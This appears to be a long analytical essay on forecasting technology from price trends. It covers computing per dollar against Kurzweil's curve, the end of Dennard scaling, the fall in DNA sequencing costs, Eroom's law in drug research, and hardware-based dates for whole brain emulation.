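Koh and Magee (2006) joined technologies together more carefully, using what they called functional metrics. A functional metric measures how well people can perform a task, whatever product they use. The researchers measured how well people could store, transport and transform information, both in physical terms and per dollar.

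| Task | Successive technologies | Physical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Storing | Punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks | Information per unit of volume |
| Transporting | Single cables, coaxial cables, optical cables | Kilobits per second |
| Transforming | Mechanical calculators, then computers using vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits | Millions of instructions per second |

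The data come with citations to the original sources, and the dollar figures are adjusted for inflation. Koh and Magee kept only products that beat every earlier one on the metric. An analyst can therefore use an incomplete history, since products that set no record are excluded anyway.

This rule produces a series of records, which can never fall, so the series would not show the doubling of disk prices in 2025 and 2026. A period of stagnation adds no points and becomes visible only when somebody sets another record. Functional metrics are therefore better suited to estimating what the best technology can do than to predicting what a buyer will pay next year.

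### Faster than exponential?

Koh and Magee fitted a constant rate of improvement to each of their six series. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) asked in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* whether the rate had been constant. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century, so they suit this question much better than a few decades of chip prices.

The team fitted a curve that includes the exponential as a special case:

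y(t) = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, α and β set its level and slope, and λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary exponential exp(α + βt). Growth is slower than exponential if λ is positive and faster if λ is negative, in which case the doubling time shrinks by 0.693 × |λ| years every year.

A doubling time that falls in a straight line eventually reaches zero, at which point performance would become infinite. If it fell from three years in 1930 to one year in 2000, it would reach zero in 2035, so the trend would have to change before then. Kurzweil's double exponential avoids this problem because its doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

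Nagy and colleagues found that λ was statistically significantly negative for all six series, even after they allowed for correlation between errors at neighbouring dates. They rejected a constant exponential rate in every case. The dates at which the fitted curves became infinite were far too uncertain to be meaningful.

This result supports Kurzweil's observation that progress had sped up, using data he did not choose, but it gives much less support to his forecast. The team also tried a double exponential and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a break, and compared the fits using a score that penalises extra parameters. The pair of exponentials scored better than the curve with λ in five of the six series, while the double exponential scored worse than that curve in four. The differences were too small to show which form fits best.

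A double exponential and a curve made of two successive exponentials nearly coincide over the historical record but separate widely within a few decades. The first implies that growth keeps accelerating, while the second implies that it sped up once, perhaps when electronics replaced mechanical parts, and has been steady since. Nordhaus's measurements of computer speed showed one major break, around the Second World War. Nagy and colleagues warn that a good fit to past data is an unreliable guide to prediction, and that if there have been two trends, there could be a third.

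### Clock speed and the end of Dennard scaling

Kurzweil attributes the recent acceleration to chips that doubled both their transistor count and their speed every 24 months. They ran faster because electrons had less distance to travel. Together these gains quadrupled computing power every two years, or doubled it every year.

A processor's clock speed, the number of cycles it runs through per second, stopped rising exponentially in 2004, according to *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* by Lila Rieber and Luke Muehlhauser. A chart in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, published the following year, projected clock speeds to 2016. Kurzweil had taken the projection from the semiconductor industry's 2002 roadmap, and actual speeds fell well short of it. As with Seagate's roadmap for disks, the producers' own plans were poor evidence that the trend would continue.

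The physical cause was the end of Dennard scaling, named after Robert Dennard of IBM, who described it with colleagues in 1974. The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Suppose engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions by a factor of 1.4, so that twice as many fit on the same area. Its capacitance, the amount of charge it stores per volt, also falls by a factor of 1.4. If the engineers lower the voltage by the same factor, they can run the transistor 1.4 times as fast. The power per transistor is then half what it was:

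(1/1.4) × (1/1.4)² × 1.4 = 1/2

Twice as many transistors, each using half the power, produce the same heat per square millimetre. For decades this let manufacturers make chips denser and faster without overheating them.

By the mid-2000s chip manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when switched off. If the voltage stays the same and clock speed still rises by a factor of 1.4, the power per transistor does not fall, and doubling the number of transistors doubles the heat. So manufacturers held clock speeds roughly steady and used the additional transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip.

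Transistors per chip kept growing exponentially. Computations per dollar did too, according to the inflation-adjusted series that Rieber and Muehlhauser made by extending Koh and Magee's data. This is good evidence for functional metrics, because a forecast of clock speed made in 2004 failed almost at once, while a forecast of computations per dollar stayed accurate for years. But extra cores speed up only programs that can run in parallel. Heat also forces part of a large chip to stay switched off at any moment, a problem known as dark silicon, which Rieber and Muehlhauser thought might slow the trend.

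Improvement in memory chips slowed more gradually. The capacity of DRAM chips quadrupled every three years for two decades. After 1998 it doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. Growth in capacity per dollar slowed as well. SRAM, a faster and more expensive kind of memory, became cheaper very quickly in the 1980s and more slowly afterwards.

The decline in memory prices had changed pace before. Tuomi cites an index of memory-chip prices that fell about 41% a year in the late 1970s, 37% a year in the early 1980s and 19% a year from 1986 to 1996. The halving time more than doubled, from 1.3 years to 3.3, while Kurzweil's curve for computing was getting steeper. Neither trend was a reliable guide to the other, even though memory and processors come from the same industry and benefit from many of the same manufacturing advances.

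### Kurzweil's curve against the record

Kurzweil's curve implied that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity*, an essay published after his 2024 sequel *The Singularity Is Nearer*, reports that even his own data were two orders of magnitude lower, at around 10¹⁴. If the curve was right for 2000, computing per dollar grew about 40,000-fold over the next 23 years, rather than the more than four million-fold it implied.

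Growth of 40,000-fold is still a doubling every 1.5 years, so computing per dollar kept growing exponentially, but its growth slowed instead of accelerating. A forecaster who assumed that the curve's doubling time in 2000, 1.2 years, would stay constant would have overestimated computing per dollar in 2023 by a factor of about 14.

An error of a factor of 100 over two decades is not extraordinary for a fast-improving technology. Farmer and Lafond's method gives a 95% interval for disks 20 years ahead that extends a factor of about 230 either side of the central forecast. Kurzweil gave no interval. He argued that errors of several orders of magnitude would shift his dates by only a few years, but this is true only if the trend stays as steep as he expected. Making up a 100-fold shortfall takes about six years if computing per dollar doubles every 0.9 years, and about ten if it doubles every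 1.5 years.

More recent hardware suggests an even slower pace. In 2023 AMD launched the Radeon RX 7600, a $270 graphics card that performs about 21 trillion ordinary 32-bit calculations per second, or 8 × 10¹³ per $1,000. Its 2025 successor, the RX 9060 XT, started at $299 and performs about 26 trillion. Computing per dollar therefore rose by less than 10% in two years, whereas on Kurzweil's curve it should have grown almost fivefold.

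Two graphics cards are a small sample, and their ratings exclude the lower-precision arithmetic in which AI chips have improved most. Still, the curve gives about 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2026, over a thousand times what the 2025 card provides at its launch price. Buyers in 2026 also face much higher prices for memory chips, which every graphics card needs.

*Halfway to the Singularity* estimates that computing per dollar will probably reach 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ in 2045, and 10¹⁹ at most. The lower range implies a doubling every three to seven years from the 2023 level. That may be too pessimistic, since it would be a sharp slowdown from the average rate since 2000. But even the essay's upper limit is 100,000 times lower than the value on Kurzweil's curve for that year.

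### What counts as exponential

Tuomi attacked the claim of exponential growth in 2002, before clock speeds stalled. He defined "exponential" strictly, as a constant percentage change, and checked the detailed record for it. Intel's processors went from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, doubling every two years on average. But doubling took about 22 months in the first decade, then 33 months, and then 54 months for the Pentium chips of the 1990s. The count jumped again when Intel moved memory onto the processor chip, which changed what the count included.

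Kurzweil replied by comparing two computers, in a passage that Rieber and Muehlhauser quote. In 1967 he had used a computer at MIT that ran a quarter of a million instructions per second and cost several million dollars. He had recently bought one for $2,000 that ran a billion per second. If the old computer cost $4 million, computing per dollar had grown by a factor of eight million, doubling roughly every 1.6 years. Kurzweil accused Tuomi of trying to prove that progress was linear. Tuomi had not claimed this, and two machines are enough to measure how much computing improved, but not whether it improved at a steady rate.

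Tuomi's price evidence fits Kurzweil's law better than Tuomi believed. Tuomi cites estimates by Ernst Berndt and colleagues of how quickly desktop computer prices fell after adjusting for improvements in quality.

| Period | Fall in price per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–1989 | 18% | 42 months |
| 1989–1994 | 34% | 20 months |
| 1994–1999 | 41% | 16 months |

Tuomi gave the halving times as about 50, 28 and 24 months, and concluded that prices had never halved every 18 months. But those are the doubling times for something that grows 18%, 34% or 41% a year. A price that falls 41% a year keeps 59% of its value, so it halves in 16 months. On these estimates, the popular version of Moore's law was too cautious for the late 1990s, and progress was accelerating.

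His argument about measurement is stronger. The economist Ariel Pakes, using another method of adjusting for quality, estimated that prices fell only 17% a year between 1995 and 2000, which is a halving time of 45 months. Economists' estimates of the slope could therefore differ almost threefold, even with sales data from the same few years. Any adjustment has to put a value on features such as a faster processor or more memory, and that value changes with what people use computers for.

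Almost no real technology would pass a strict test of exponential growth, because costs scatter and slopes vary. For a forecaster, it is more useful to know how large an error comes from assuming exponential growth than whether the growth is strictly exponential. The economist Arnold Kling, discussing Tuomi's article, notes that a doubling time closer to three years than to 18 months would matter greatly for predictions like Kurzweil's. Over 25 years, computing per dollar grows about 100,000-fold if it doubles every 18 months, but only about 320-fold if it doubles every three years.

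### Modis on data and ceilings

In *The Singularity Myth*, the forecaster Theodore Modis (2005) accuses Kurzweil of neglecting ordinary scientific practice by failing to define terms precisely, check data thoroughly or estimate uncertainties. Some of this is easy to confirm. Kurzweil's essay gives no rule for choosing its 49 machines. It also credits a machine called Robinson with breaking the German Enigma cipher, although the Robinson machines worked on a different cipher. Rieber and Muehlhauser wanted to check a 2012 version of the curve but could not find its data sources or tell whether it was adjusted for inflation.

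Nagy and colleagues also found an upward bend in Koh and Magee's independent data, so poor documentation did not create the bend. The missing uncertainties were a more serious problem, because a realistic interval around the 2023 projection would have covered several orders of magnitude, and readers would have taken the dates less literally.

Modis (2011) also objects in principle, arguing in *There Will Be No Singularity* that every real exponential is the early part of some S-curve and that growth has reached up to about 13% of its ceiling by the time it looks explosive. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he concludes that only about one more order of magnitude of growth would remain from that point.

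Growth must have some ceiling, and Kurzweil accepts this, though he places the limits of matter and energy beyond the present century. The weak step in Modis's argument is from "looks explosive" to 13%. An exponential curve has no particular point at which it turns upwards, and the apparent bend moves when the scale of the axis changes. Computing per dollar already looked explosive in 2000, and it has since grown thousands of times over, far more than one order of magnitude. Modis's argument does not solve the problem of estimating an S-curve's ceiling from its early part.

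Modis's other test uses a list of major milestones in the history of the universe, life and technology, which had been arriving at ever shorter intervals. If the intervals had kept shrinking exponentially, new milestones should have appeared in 2008, 2015 and 2018. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis counts none, and his S-curve puts the next at around 2033. Dated forecasts are a fair way to test the two curves, but the result depends on what the judge counts as a milestone, while computing per dollar has a defined unit.

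### Whether buyers want more

Demand, as well as physics, could limit progress. Better chips require expensive research and factories, and companies invest in them only if they expect enough buyers. Suppose a company could cut the cost of making a component from $20 to $10. If its only customers are 1,000 laboratories that already pay $200 each, the improvement earns it $10,000. If a million households would also buy the component at $15, it earns a further $5 million. Each round of improvement therefore depends on a new and larger group of customers who could not quite afford the last one. A company needs these customers for the next generation of chips even if the payoff 30 years away would be huge.

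The history of chips fits this account. Tuomi describes an industry that repeatedly ran short of uses for the chips it could make until new products created demand, first calculators and digital watches, then larger computers, the IBM PC and the internet. Between 1982 and 1985, the number of instructions per second that Intel's best processors could run did not rise. In 1983 customers had told chip makers to expect enormous orders, but actual demand was about a third of what the customers had predicted, and prices collapsed.

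One reply is that people find uses for whatever computing they can afford. Few households in 1990 wanted a thousand times more storage, but digital photographs and video later filled it. The reply is often right, but it makes the forecast depend on several technologies. Cheap storage was of little use for video until processors, cameras and network connections improved, and a delay in any of them could have reduced demand for the others.

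Another reply is that money not spent on computers will go to other research, which may eventually make computers easier to improve. If the economy keeps growing, a decade of reduced investment could then delay computing by only a few years. This is a reasonable defence of technological progress in general, but it defends Kurzweil's curve less well, because the curve gives a value for every year. By 2023, computing per dollar was already a hundredfold below that value.

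Lack of demand was a more pressing worry in the early 2010s, when many people were satisfied with the computers they had. By 2026 the problem had become high demand from AI data centres. This demand funds new factories and research, which should eventually make computing cheaper, but in the meantime it has raised component prices for everyone else.

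## DNA sequencing: cheaper genomes and the output of medicine

DNA sequencing, which determines the order of the chemical units in a genome, became cheaper much faster than its trend line implied, while disk storage and computing fell short of the boldest forecasts. MIT Technology Review's *The Other Exponentials* (2004) put the cost of sequencing at $10 per base pair in 1990 and forecast one cent in 2005. If the cost had kept falling at that rate, sequencing a person's 3.2 billion base pairs would have cost $32,000 by 2020.

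A thousandfold fall in 15 years is a drift of

μ = −ln(1,000)/15 = −0.46

The price of sequencing was falling 37% a year, which halves it every 18 months, as in the popular version of Moore's law. At one cent per base pair, a genome costs $32 million. Another 15 years at the same rate would reduce that to about $32,000.

The cost of sequencing a genome fell below $32,000 in April 2010, ten years earlier than forecast. By August 2020 it was $689, about one forty-sixth of the forecast. These cost figures come from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funded. *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* (Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, 2026) reproduces the whole series.

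Part of the error came from the starting point, which was $32 million when the institute's figure for October 2005 was $13.8 million. The same slope from the correct starting point still gives $13,800 for 2020, which is 20 times too high.

The article also extrapolated from the capacity of a $400 iPod, which had doubled in a year to 20 gigabytes, and forecast that a pocket device would hold 20 million gigabytes in 20 years. At the lowest disk price of November 2025, $400 bought about 42,000 gigabytes, in drives too big for a pocket. The storage forecast was about 500 times too high, while the sequencing forecast was 46 times too cautious. A reader in 2004 could not have told from the two price records in which direction each forecast would be wrong.

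### The break of 2008

| Period | Cost per genome | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 – October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 35% | 1.6 years |
| October 2007 – October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 82% | 5 months |
| October 2011 – April 2015 | $7,743 to $4,211 | 16% | 4 years |
| July 2015 – May 2022 | $1,363 to $525 | 13% | 5 years |

Until October 2007 the forecast's slope was almost exactly right. The centres were then using Sanger sequencing, which reads DNA in fragments of 500 to 600 bases. In January 2008 the series switched to second-generation machines, which spread a huge number of shorter fragments over a glass surface, attach a coloured tag to each base, and photograph them together. Over the next four years the cost fell 923-fold, compared with about sixfold under the old trend.

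The size of the break depends on the metric. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of a million bases of raw sequence fell 26-fold, from $397 to $15, but the cost of a genome fell only fivefold. The new machines produced shorter fragments, which are harder to place, so the institute assumed that they had to read each part of the genome 30 times on average, compared with six for the old machines.

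The cost per genome in this series is also partly theoretical. Wetterstrand and LoTempio (2026), in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, explain that the institute calculated it from raw sequence of all kinds, and that human DNA made up most of the centres' output only from 2009. The figures since 2008 assume that laboratories can align the fragments to an existing human genome. A high-quality genome assembled from scratch is a different product, which Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand price at around $20,000.

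The evidence for the break in the price trend was in the laboratories, where the new machines arrived around 2006 and 2007. There was no sign of it in the price record of 2004. The institute often collected figures on new machines before the centres used them in production.

A realistic forecast interval would have included the actual price. Sequencing was among the most volatile of the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's test, but even their general relation between rate of improvement and noise gives a noise level (K) of 0.37 for a drift of −0.46. With 15 years of data, the 95% interval for a forecast 15 years ahead then extends a factor of about 210 either side of the central figure. Under this model, the chance of a price as low as the actual one would have been about 8%.

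### The plateau and the newest prices

In 2010, near the end of the steepest fall, Physics Today reported that the cost of sequencing a genome seemed to be dropping tenfold each year, and that a speaker had predicted the $1,000 genome within a couple of years. At that rate, a genome that cost $29,092 in October 2010 would have cost about three cents by late 2016. The actual cost in November 2016 was $1,356, about 47,000 times the projected cost. It first fell below $1,000 in February 2019.

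The cost of sequencing a genome barely changed between 2012 and early 2015, then fell by two thirds in three months when the sequencing centres adopted a new system from Illumina. According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, the system's chemistry was largely unchanged, and the gain came from running many machines in parallel.

Weak competition may explain some of the plateau. Illumina's machines came to dominate the centres' output, and at the start of 2013 the institute stopped collecting figures on two rival makes. Genetic Literacy Project's *The $100 genome* (2023) reports that a new rival, Ultima Genomics, announced a $100 genome when the usual cost was about $600, and that Illumina soon unveiled machines that could sequence a genome for $200.

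The institute's series has probably ended. In May 2026, Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2026) still stopped at 2022. Sequencing had become so cheap and widespread that the institute had less reason to fund large centres, and without them it could not calculate the costs. The last two data points are weak because each covers a quarter in which the centres produced only enough raw sequence for about 23 human genomes, compared with 13,000 in the quarter to November 2020.

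Newer prices come from manufacturers. In February, Illumina (2026) launched a more complete kind of genome at a list price of $395, including consumables and analysis. In October, Ultima Genomics (2026) announced an upgrade that it said would enable a $60 genome.

The institute's figure of $525 for May 2022 includes labour, equipment and overheads, which a manufacturer's headline price, such as Ultima's $60, may leave out. Joining the two figures to show costs falling 39% a year again could therefore be misleading. Ultima's price alone fell from $100 at the start of 2023 to $60, or about 13% a year, the same rate as the institute's series after 2015. The plateau seems to have continued from a lower starting price.

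The equipment cost per genome depends on how much of a machine's capacity the laboratory uses. In February Ultima Genomics (2026) priced its larger machine at $1.25 million and put its capacity at more than 60,000 genomes a year. If that price is spread over three years, as in the institute's accounts, the machine adds about $7 to the cost of each genome at full capacity. A laboratory that used a tenth of the capacity would pay about $70 per genome for the machine, more than the advertised price of the genome.

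The 2004 forecast may still prove too optimistic. It predicted that the cost would fall 37% a year, but the actual cost has been falling about 13% a year. In 2020 the forecast cost was 46 times the actual cost, a gap that would close around 2032 at these rates.

### Eroom's law

Most forecasters had medicine in mind as the use for cheap sequencing, but the best-known measure of medical research output fell as sequencing got cheaper. In 2012 the drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated how many new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved each year per billion dollars the industry spent on research and development, adjusted for inflation. They found that this number had halved about every nine years since 1950, and named the trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

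The sixty years to 2010 contain 6.7 such halvings, a hundredfold decline. Approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year until around 2010, while spending per drug kept growing. *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry* puts research spending per new drug at $2.17 billion by 2010, including the cost of failures. The post extends the trend to 2329, when a single drug would cost more than the world's entire economic output. Its author calls this extrapolation ludicrous, and it is a reminder that extrapolating a decline is no more reliable than extrapolating an improvement.

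In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell contrasts this record with the tools of drug research, many of which became orders of magnitude cheaper over the same period. The contrast is real, but it is a weak test of whether cheap genomes increase the output of medicine. A genome still cost about $29,000 at the end of the data, and drugs take many years to develop, so almost none of the drugs counted could have benefited from the low prices that followed.

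Counting approvals also gives a COVID vaccine that billions of people received the same weight as a drug with a marginal benefit, and an approval today requires different evidence from one in the 1960s. Scannell acknowledges these problems and points out that several measures of financial return have declined too, although only since about 2000.

The 2012 paper proposed four causes. Each new drug has to improve on a growing stock of good, cheap old ones, which Scannell calls the "better than the Beatles" problem. Regulators have demanded more evidence since the drug thalidomide was found to cause birth defects. Companies got used to solving problems by adding money and staff. They also overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening of chemicals would improve a drug's chances of success in patients. In Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell still considers these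 causes broadly right for the period up to 2010, but thinks blaming the regulator is unfair because regulators reflect what society expects.

Scannell's later work focuses on the last cause. Before testing a drug in people, researchers test it in models such as diseased mice or cultured cells. About 90% of projects that reach human trials fail, although most presumably looked good in the models. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), by Scannell and Bosley, argues that small differences in how well a model predicts results in patients have a very large effect. In the interview, Scannell broadly accepts that raising the correlation between results in the model and results in patients by 0.1 can help as much as screening a hundred times as many candidates.

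This theory also explains why productivity kept falling. Good models led to effective drugs. Once the patents expired, those drugs became cheap, and further research on the same diseases offered little profit. Companies moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's, where the models are poor. The theory is more specific than the common "low-hanging fruit" explanation, which is that researchers have already found the easy drugs. Scannell and Bosley object that the low-hanging fruit explanation is often circular, because people judge how hard the remaining drugs are to find by how unproductive the research has become.

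The decline stopped around 2010. Scannell's essay cites a 2020 study by Ringel and colleagues that found a modest recovery in drugs per dollar, and approvals have roughly doubled since then. But each new drug now has fewer eligible patients, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases. In the interview, Scannell says the record since 2010 is roughly flat. Either way, Eroom's law would have been a poor forecast after 2010.

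### How much one cheap step can save

A simple formula shows why a large fall in the price of one input may barely affect the cost of the final product. If a step takes a share s of the total cost and becomes k times cheaper, while everything else stays the same, the new total is this fraction of the old one:

(1 − s) + s/k

Suppose sequencing accounts for 10% of the cost of developing a drug. If sequencing becomes 1,000 times cheaper, the total cost falls to 0.9 + 0.0001, or 90.01% of what it was. If sequencing were free, the total would still be 90%. Halving the price of sequencing lowers the total to 95%, which is already half of the possible saving.

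A 10% saving lets the same budget produce 11% more drugs. At the pace of Eroom's law, rising costs elsewhere would cancel that gain in about 16 months.

The 10% is only an example, but larger shares lead to a similar conclusion. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* divides research spending into discovery, preclinical work and development, with development making up 50% to 58% of the total. If discovery and preclinical work became free, drugs would still cost at least half as much as before. That saving would offset only seven to nine years of Eroom's law.

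In the clinic, interpretation is often the bottleneck, the step that limits the result when the others improve. The Genetic Literacy Project reports that interpreting a genome and counselling the patient often cost several thousand dollars. If they cost $3,000, cutting the price of sequencing from $600 to $100 reduces the total bill from $3,600 to $3,100, or by 14%. Similar reasoning applies to brain emulation, where scanning may be the limiting step.

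The formula can even be too optimistic, because the other steps may become more expensive. Scannell suggests that when one part of drug research becomes cheaper, the companies that control the remaining bottlenecks may earn more. He raises this possibility about AI tools, which he thinks could move the bottleneck without changing the whole system's returns much.

### Work that was too expensive before

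The most important objection to the formula is that it assumes people will keep doing the same work. If a task is so expensive that nobody does it, its share of spending is zero, so the formula shows no benefit from making it cheaper. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand describe several kinds of research that became practical as sequencing costs fell. They work for the institute, so they have an interest in its success, but their examples are specific and easy to date.

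Cheaper sequencing has helped researchers search for the causes of Mendelian diseases, which result from changes of very strong effect in a single gene. In 2010 Ng and colleagues found the gene responsible for one such disease by comparing the exomes of a few people who had it with those of unaffected people. The exome is the small part of the genome that codes for proteins, and sequencing it cost about a third as much as sequencing a whole genome. Ten exomes would have cost roughly $100,000 at April 2010 prices, compared with about $24 million at October 2007 prices. The US National Human Genome Research Institute later funded centres that used this approach to look for the causes of Mendelian diseases in general.

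Cancer research changed in a similar way. To find the mutations in a tumour, researchers sequence both the tumour and the patient's healthy tissue, and they need many patients to see which mutations matter. Sequencing both genomes for 300 patients would have cost $4.3 billion in October 2007 and $315,000 in May 2022. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US government project that produced its data between about 2007 and 2014, helped identify nearly 300 genes that drive cancers. Doctors increasingly sequence a patient's tumour to help choose drugs.

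The Cancer Genome Atlas started with selected genes and moved on to exomes because whole genomes were still too expensive. HapMap, an earlier survey of human genetic variation, might have cost more than $2.5 billion if its researchers had sequenced every participant's whole genome, so they sequenced selected regions and tested the variants they found in more people. Neither project depended on whole-genome sequencing falling to a particular price. Researchers who badly want a result find cheaper ways to get part of it, so it is hard to predict from a price trend when a capability will arrive.

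For drug development, the formula also leaves out any improvement in the success rate. If genetic evidence helped companies choose better projects, and 15% of projects succeeded in human trials instead of 10%, the same number of projects would yield 50% more drugs, compared with the 11% from free sequencing in the earlier example. Scannell credits genetics with part of the improvement since 2010, because identifying patients who share a simple genetic fault makes it easier to build a good model of their disease.

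The effect of sequencing on drug output is hard to measure. Productivity stayed flat for fifteen years instead of continuing to halve every nine, which left drugs per dollar about three times higher than Eroom's law would have predicted. Sequencing can account for only part of this difference, because the improvement began before cheap genomes could have influenced many approvals. Drug counts also leave out some of the clearest benefits of sequencing, such as diagnosing a newborn in intensive care.

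Cheaper sequencing has helped less with common diseases. The 2004 article predicted that in the 2020s a test costing about a dollar would reveal a person's susceptibility to disease by reading the 10 million base pairs where people differ. Laboratories can already test nearly two million variants for about $50, using chips instead of sequencing. But a common disease often involves dozens or hundreds of variants, most with weak effects, and researchers struggle to tell which of them cause it. Finding them all would take very large studies. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand expect the main obstacle to be combining patients' data in ways that respect their consent, rather than the price of sequencing.

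## Brain emulation dated from memory and processing prices

A price trend gives a date for a capability if the forecaster also knows how much of the product the capability needs and how much someone will pay. For machine intelligence, forecasters have often taken the need from the human brain. Grace (2015) lists what the calculation requires: the price of computing hardware, how fast that price is falling, how much hardware would do what a brain does, and how much anyone is likely to spend. The date is then

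date = t₀ + T·log₂(N / (B·P₀))

where N is the number of operations per second needed, B is the budget in dollars, P₀ is the operations per second that a dollar buys in the starting year t₀, and T is the doubling time of computing per dollar. The fraction is the shortfall, or how many times too slow today's hardware is at that budget, and the logarithm converts it into doublings. A thousandfold shortfall takes ten doublings, or 15 years if computing per dollar doubles every 18 months.

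### Moravec's estimate from the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He described the retina as detecting edges and motion at a million points about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina took a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

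Moravec set the budget at $1,000, arguing that machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans. He concluded from the trend in computing per dollar that suitable computers would appear in the 2020s.

Moravec was about right on processing. At its 2025 launch price, the AMD graphics card discussed in the section on Kurzweil supplies 87 million MIPS per $1,000, if one calculation counts as one instruction. But he also estimated that the brain's connections hold the equivalent of 100 terabytes. In September 2026, $1,000 bought only about 20 terabytes of disk, and the fast memory that a running program needs costs far more.

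Moravec's dates changed surprisingly little when his inputs did. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10 trillion operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the required speed tenfold, because brain neurons are larger than retinal ones, and cut the budget to $1,000. These changes required a hundred times more computing per dollar, but newer data showed computing costs falling faster, so he arrived at a date of about 2030.

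### The 2008 roadmap

Moravec wanted to match what the brain does, and he doubted that his figure would be enough to simulate actual neurons. Whole brain emulation is more demanding because it requires scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a roadmap for it in *Whole Brain Emulation*, after a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

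In exponential trends fitted to past prices, memory per dollar grew tenfold every 4.8 years, doubling every 1.4 years. Processing grew tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers.

The supercomputer trend is weaker evidence than it looks because Sandberg and Bostrom had hardly any prices. They had data on the speed of the world's 500 fastest machines from 1993 to 2008. They used one price, about $100 million for the Roadrunner machine at Los Alamos, and assumed that speed per dollar would rise as fast as speed had. This assumption holds only if the top machines do not become more expensive.

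The computing needed depends on how much biological detail the model must include, which nobody knew. Most workshop participants expected the answer to lie between a spiking network, which records when neurons fire and how strongly they are connected, and the metabolome, which adds the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Electrophysiology falls between these and tracks voltages and currents in many small compartments of each neuron. The roadmap assumes 10¹⁵ compartments, each needing 1,000 operations per step at 10,000 steps per second, which comes to 10²² operations per second.

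| Level of detail | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Date from memory | Date from processing, supercomputer trend | Date from processing, ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | 10,000 | 10²² | 2019 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | 1,000,000 | 10²⁵ | 2029 | 2044 | 2087 |

All these dates are meant to assume a budget of $1 million, but the supercomputer dates match the roadmap's formula only for a $100 million machine. For $1 million, the formula gives 2026, 2041 and 2052. The roadmap also puts the spiking network's requirement at 10¹⁸ operations per second, but 10¹⁵ connections, each requiring 10 operations per step at 1,000 steps a second, come to 10¹⁹.

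Correcting both slips makes the shortfall a thousand times larger, yet the date for a spiking network moves only from 2019 to 2030.

### Why the dates look firmer than they are

A tenfold error in the hardware requirement, the budget or the starting price moves the predicted date by about 3.3 doubling times (log₂ 10). That is 3.7 years on the supercomputer trend and 6.4 years on the trend for ordinary computers. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that exact numbers were unnecessary because a tenfold increase in complexity added only about five years.

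The arithmetic is correct, and it is a strength of the method, but the uncertainty about the brain is far larger than a factor of ten. The roadmap's estimates run from 10¹⁵ operations per second for a model of whole groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for one that tracks single molecules. The corresponding dates run from 2008 to 2111 on the fast supercomputer trend and from 2023 to 2201 on the slower one.

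An error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date more, because it stretches the whole wait. For emulation at the level of electrophysiology, a $100 million machine in 2008 was too slow by a factor of about ten million. Closing that gap takes 26 years if computing per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 years, and 45 years if tenfold growth takes 6.4 years. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance*, graphics processors have taken 8.2 years to improve tenfold, which would make the wait 57 years. At that rate, a tenfold error in the estimate of computing required also shifts the date by 8.2 years instead of 3.7. If computing per dollar levels off too early, a $100 million machine will never be fast enough.

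### Scanning and neuroscience as separate requirements

Besides hardware, brain emulation requires a brain scan and a way to turn the scan into a running model. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) gives each of these three requirements its own uncertain date. A Monte Carlo model draws the unknown quantities at random many times and counts how often each outcome occurs. In each of the paper's 100,000 runs, emulation arrived when the last requirement was met.

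For hardware, each run drew a level of detail centred on electrophysiology and a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. Sandberg fitted S-curves to random resamples of Koh and Magee's computing data. He assumed that serious work on scanning would begin at a random time within 30 years and typically take about another decade, an estimate based on the effort to sequence the human genome. He gave neuroscience a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years, because nobody knew what kind of problem interpreting a scan would be.

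Waiting for the last of several requirements pushes the date back. If hardware, scanning and neuroscience each had an independent 50% chance of being ready by some year, the chance that all three were ready would be only 12.5%. (In the model they are partly linked, since scanning and neuroscience start together.)

| Computing data and curve | Median date | Middle half of dates | Hardware last | Scanning last | Neuroscience last | Hardware never sufficient |
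|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee, S-curve | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 56% | 8% | 35% | 20% |
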